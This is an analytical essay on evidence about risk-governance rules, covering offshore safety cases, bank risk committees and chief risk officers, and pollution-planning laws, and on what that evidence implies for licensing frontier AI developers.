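The offshore industry's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, studied the new regime almost at once and reported "a substantial reduction in risk" in 1995, but it based this finding on risk figures in a limited number of safety cases. If operators had written those cases to reach a reassuring conclusion, the figures would have shown an improvement whether or not the platforms were safer. The regulator left open the possibility of studying accident statistics later.

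Researchers from Aberdeen University also interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. Managers generally supported safety cases and thought they had directed attention and money to the most important risks. They also complained of bureaucracy and feared a return to prescription through the supporting regulations. The industry's costs to the end of 1995 were between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion, at the low end of the forecast.

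Woolfson's *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* argued that the industry had used the idea of goal-setting to resist specific targets and keep wide discretion. In 2018 the regulator warned that some operators had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*.

Accident records might not settle the question in any case. Suppose that an industry has a 5% chance of a disaster each year and that safety cases halve it. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is then:

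- without safety cases: 0.95^20 ≈ 36%
- with safety cases: 0.975^20 ≈ 60%.

Two clean decades would therefore be only about 1.7 times as likely if safety cases worked that well as if they did nothing.

Sujan (2016) cites studies that found a lack of evidence for safety cases as a tool of regulatory oversight. Habli and colleagues, who themselves work on safety cases, call the evidence for the method's value "poor". The main study of its effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and accounts of successful projects amount to detailed anecdotes. They add that hardly any safety method has better evidence, and that the useful question is whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed technical standards.

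Supervisors also have no reliable way to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. Some researchers have proposed methods, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Supervisors who receive a safety case for an AI model will have to read it, repeat some of its tests and question the people who know the model best.

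## Studies that compare many firms

Investigators wrote about Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook and the Nimrod because something had gone wrong. They seldom write long reports about firms whose risk governance worked, so failures alone cannot show which arrangements prevent harm. Finding that most failed banks had a weak risk officer would matter only if weak risk officers were less common at banks that survived. Studies of many firms can make this comparison, but researchers must measure governance from outside, and firms with good governance may be better run in other ways too.

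### Four studies of American banks

Most of the evidence on prescribed posts and committees comes from banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks with stronger and more independent risk functions were safer. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, looked at what banks did after appointing chief risk officers. Two later studies use the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which forced many large banks to set up a risk committee of the board: Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, and Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*

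Several of the results concern "tail risk", which in these studies means the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

| Study | Banks and years | Comparison | Main result | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 large listed banks, 1995–2010 | Stronger and weaker risk functions, across banks and within the same bank over time | A risk function one standard deviation stronger went with 5% to 13% less tail risk | A cautious bank may choose both strong controls and low risk |
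| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | The 157 largest banks, 1995–2010 | Banks with and without a chief risk officer | Banks with one made more use of the riskiest derivatives | A bank that plans to expand in derivatives may hire a risk officer first |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 banks, 2005–2015 | Banks the law forced to change, and banks that already complied | No fall in risk from a forced committee or a forced risk officer | Only 14 banks had to add a committee, and only four a risk officer |
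| Stulz and colleagues | Listed banks with over $10 billion in assets, 2003–2018 | Each bank before and after it set up a committee, by choice or under the law | No fall in risk after a forced committee; fewer bad loans where a bank had chosen an expert one | Banks that chose a committee may have been readier to use it |

### A post and its influence

Ellul and Yerramilli built an index from six facts about each bank:

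- whether it had a chief risk officer, or someone doing an equivalent job
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board committee that oversaw risk had an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's.

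Only one of the six measures records whether a bank had a risk officer. The other five are rough signs of how much influence the risk officer and the committee had. These five became more important over time, because the share of banks with a risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008. Even in 2009, fewer than half of the banks had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives.

The average bank's shares fell by 4.7% on its worst days. By the estimates in the table, the shares of a bank with a risk function one standard deviation stronger would have fallen by about 4.1% to 4.4%. Banks with stronger risk functions in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and about 11% less tail risk during the 2007–2008 crisis. However, Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying the crisis figures to ordinary years.

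Pernell and colleagues found a much less reassuring result for nearly the same years when they studied banks' use of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a currency. According to a University of Toronto account of the study, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives, but no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

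The study offers two explanations. First, risk managers had lost standing during the boom of the 1990s and had begun to present themselves as able to increase profits for a given amount of risk. They kept this aim when new laws in the early 2000s led banks to promote them. Second, other managers may have become less careful because risk now seemed to be somebody else's job, an effect known as moral licensing.

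Both sets of findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Pernell and colleagues recorded the creation of a post, regardless of the appointee's power, while the index mostly measures standing within the bank. The studies also looked at different outcomes, and a bank can hold more derivatives yet lose less on its worst days if someone keeps the positions within limits. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions.

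According to Pernell, though, the new risk officers had been given "a lot more power", and the trouble was what they used it for. An AI developer could have a senior, well-paid and influential head of risk who sees the job as getting models released with the least delay. A supervisor should therefore look at what the officer is supposed to achieve and what earns the officer a bonus. Canada may offer a comparison, since many of its banks also appointed chief risk officers but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell did not know whether the Canadian officers had different aims or whether chief executives and investors controlled them better.

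The main doubt about Ellul and Yerramilli's result is whether strong risk functions made banks safer or whether banks with a cautious culture tended to have strong risk functions. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in culture, and used further statistical methods to allow for changes in a bank's appetite for risk. They concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, but that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

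They also found that the banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade and did not strengthen them any faster. This suggests that firms may not learn from accidents, which is a reason for an outside body to demand improvement. The finding also gives reason to doubt that a new post will change much at a bank whose culture produced the losses.

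### When the law forces a bank to add a committee

A mandate is a better test of what a regulator can achieve, because it changes the structure at banks that had not chosen it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared the change in risk at those banks with the change at banks that already complied:

effect = (risk after − risk before, forced banks) − (risk after − risk before, banks that already complied)

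Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the end of the financial crisis or other parts of the new law. Risk fell in both groups, slightly more at the banks that already had a committee. The estimated effect of requiring a committee was close to zero. A separate comparison of banks just above and just below the law's $10 billion threshold also showed no difference.

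Forcing banks to have risk officers appeared to make matters worse, as those banks' daily share prices became about 23% more volatile relative to the typical bank. This is weak evidence that risk officers are harmful. It rests on four banks, and risk had risen more at the comparison banks during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

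A sample this small cannot rule out a modest benefit either. But Stulz and colleagues, whose data cover five more years, also found no reduction in risk at banks that the law required to set up a committee. They found that banks that had chosen to set one up before 2010 had less tail risk afterwards, though their share prices were more volatile from day to day.

The benefit was clearest at banks that had voluntarily set up a committee with expert members. Increasing the share of experts from none to half the committee was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of assets, compared with an average level of about 0.5%. Expertise showed no such benefit at banks that were required to have a committee. The measure of expertise is crude because it counts anyone with an MBA.

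Stulz and colleagues argue that a risk committee helps a bank only where risk is too complicated for the whole board to follow from ordinary accounts. Before the law required these committees, the banks that had them tended to be large and complex, with thinner capital reserves. Boards with more financial experts were less likely to have one, perhaps because the full board could do the work itself. Similarly, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more experienced directors had weaker separate risk functions. Both results support letting each firm choose its own means of managing risk.

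These studies support outcome-based requirements less strongly for frontier AI developers. The $10 billion threshold covered many fairly simple lenders that had little need for a committee, whereas every frontier developer has risks that are hard for a general board to follow. A mandate limited to such companies would create fewer useless committees.

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed committee chairs in 2017, for more than two hours on average. The chairs described active committees that gathered information without going through the chief executive. None of them wanted to give the work back to the audit committee, even at banks where the law had forced the change. Required committees may therefore have benefits that the risk figures don't measure. But the chairs were describing their own work, and when asked how often they disagreed with management over risk policy, they averaged 1.7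 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum).

The chairs also reported spending about 54% of meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections. It is less clear whether this crowded out more important subjects. The researchers had two language models read the interviews with bank chairs and judge whether committees left enough time for new issues. Among interviews with a clear answer, the share indicating enough time was 38% according to one model and 75% according to the other. A regulator that prescribes a committee for AI developers should still estimate how many hours its requirements will take, because a committee that meets four times a year has limited time.

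### Whose risk the committee controls

A bank's shareholders benefit when tail risk falls, but they may still want more risk than is good for everyone else, because they keep the profits from a successful gamble while the public bears some of the losses from a bad one. Wishnick (2026), in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, argues that the American rules on risk committees never dealt with this conflict. The rules require meetings, reports and a charter, but except on the danger of running out of cash, they do not require the committee to protect the safety of the bank or the financial system.

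Wishnick read the risk committee charters of the 16 largest banking organisations that the Federal Reserve regulates, as of September 2024. Ten of the charters never mentioned safety, soundness or financial stability, though adding such a duty would take little. JPMorgan Chase's charter, for example, gives the committee a duty to try to preserve the safety and soundness of its insured banks. A charter doesn't determine what a committee does, and the Federal Reserve's supervisors may press committees on these subjects in private, so the count is better evidence about the rules than about how directors behave.

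The conflict is probably sharper in AI. When a bank fails, its shareholders lose their investment in the same event that hurts the public. A developer whose model helped someone make a biological weapon might also collapse, but its investors would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Stulz and colleagues point out that a good risk committee may lead a bank to take more risk, because directors are more confident that they can manage it. That can be sensible for a bank's owners, but a developer that trained a more dangerous model because it trusted its new committee would largely be risking other people's lives. A licence that prescribes a committee should therefore state the committee's purpose as well as its membership, as the attorneys general did for OpenAI's committee.

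### Planning without a prescribed plan

Most of the evidence on letting firms choose how to meet a requirement comes from factories. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) examines laws on toxic chemicals that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. Each plant had to review how it used the chemicals and set its own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those covered by such laws with the rest.

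Plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process to produce less waste. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution prevention programmes and how they designed them, and also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases.

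Both studies depend on what plants report about their own pollution. According to a working paper on the same programmes, closer monitoring can make reported releases go up or down, depending on whether regulators can check the figures. Some of the improvement might therefore be in the reporting rather than in actual pollution. States that passed planning laws may also have differed from other states in ways that affected pollution.

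A more important limit for choosing between the two designs is that Bennear's study included no plants that had to adopt a prescribed committee or reporting line instead of planning. It compared plants that had to plan with plants that did not, so it shows that required planning can be better than no such requirement, but not that it is better than a prescribed structure.

The result also comes from conditions that suit planning unusually well. A plant can weigh its chemicals every year, and it often saves money by wasting less of them. A frontier developer that studies its risks has no comparable saving to gain and is more likely to find a reason to delay a profitable model. No one can measure the risk it avoided, either. A law that made developers plan would probably achieve less than the factory laws did, unless it also made them follow their plans and required inspections.

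### How structures come to count as compliance

Box-ticking can look like simple bad faith, but the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how it can spread even when most people involved are sincere. The theory grew out of American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without explaining what an employer had to do to avoid it. The process then runs roughly as follows:

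1. The law is vague, so firms need a way to show that they are complying. They create visible structures, such as an equal opportunity office, a written policy or a grievance procedure.
2. Personnel managers, lawyers and consultants recommend these structures to other firms, which copy them. Having them becomes a sign of a well-run company.
3. Employees and their lawyers come to see the structures as what the law requires, and argue about whether a firm has them.
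4. Judges and regulators begin to accept the structures as evidence of compliance, without looking closely at whether they reduce discrimination.

Firms eventually help decide the meaning of the law that was supposed to govern them. Edelman called this the endogeneity of law. A "symbolic structure" in this theory can still have real effects. A grievance procedure can help employees at one firm and do nothing at another, and the danger is that a court treats the two alike.

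According to this theory, a broad requirement can also lead to box-ticking, which is usually associated with detailed rules. A licence that required only "effective risk governance" could, after some years, become an unwritten requirement for whatever committees the leading developers happened to have. Black expected British financial firms to converge in much this way. The EU code of practice would allow the same thing, because it defines best practice as what developers accept as best.

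Research on banks gives the theory some support. Balasubramanyan and colleagues report that Hines and Peters, in a 2015 study of financial institutions that voluntarily formed risk committees between 1994 and 2008, concluded that the effect was largely symbolic, so voluntary committees evidently don't always make a difference. By contrast, Stulz and colleagues found benefits from them, though these were clearest where the members had relevant expertise.

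Symbolic promises sometimes lead to real changes. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when this happens, using American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had committed to policing their own compliance. They were more likely to keep that commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

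The main weakness is again that the promises were not assigned at random. Plants that volunteered may have already meant to improve, and regulators choose which plants to inspect. Even so, the finding about poor compliers seems to count against trying to reform careless firms by letting them design their own controls.

### Applying the findings to a handful of developers

No comparable study of AI developers exists yet. The closest one scored twelve developers' safety frameworks, but it assessed what the companies had promised and did not compare the scores with any measure of harm.

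The number of companies is a serious obstacle. Suppose that three of six frontier developers have a strong risk function, and a supervisor ranks all six by how well they handled warnings over the past year. There are 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 equally likely ways for three particular companies to be spread over the six places if governance makes no difference. Even if the three strong ones took the top three places, the probability of that happening by chance would be

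1/20 = 5%

With only five developers, two of them strong, it would be 10%. Even the best possible result would barely count as evidence, and a small improvement would be undetectable. The bank studies also had a price for every trading day, including about a dozen "worst days" per bank each year. AI developers have no daily measure of how close they came to a catastrophe, and most have not had their present governance long enough to compare one period with another.

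The numerical estimates therefore don't carry over to AI laboratories. The estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's index doesn't show how much safer a laboratory would become if it paid its head of risk more.

Some of the explanations are more likely to apply to AI developers, because they depend more on how organisations behave than on what they sell. Whether a company makes loans or trains models, it can appoint someone to satisfy a supervisor and then ignore that person. Colleagues can also become less careful about risk once a risk officer arrives. These are good reasons to expect little from a licence condition that only requires a company to create a post, even though the evidence against such conditions comes from a few dozen banks.

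The findings on expertise are harder to apply to AI developers. A bank can recruit directors who have managed risk through several financial crises, but nobody has managed a frontier developer's risks for that long. Researchers do not know whether a former bank risk officer, a nuclear safety engineer or a machine-learning researcher would make the better committee member. A licence that required "relevant expertise" would need to leave the kind of expertise unspecified for now.

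Short and Toffel's results are probably most useful to a supervisor of a few companies, who can watch each one closely and record which promises it keeps. Their finding about promises made without a threat is less relevant, because a licence holder has no choice about its conditions. But if a developer publishes its evaluations late or skips a promised review, the supervisor learns something about that developer long before any disaster, and has a reason to allow it less freedom in how it governs itself.
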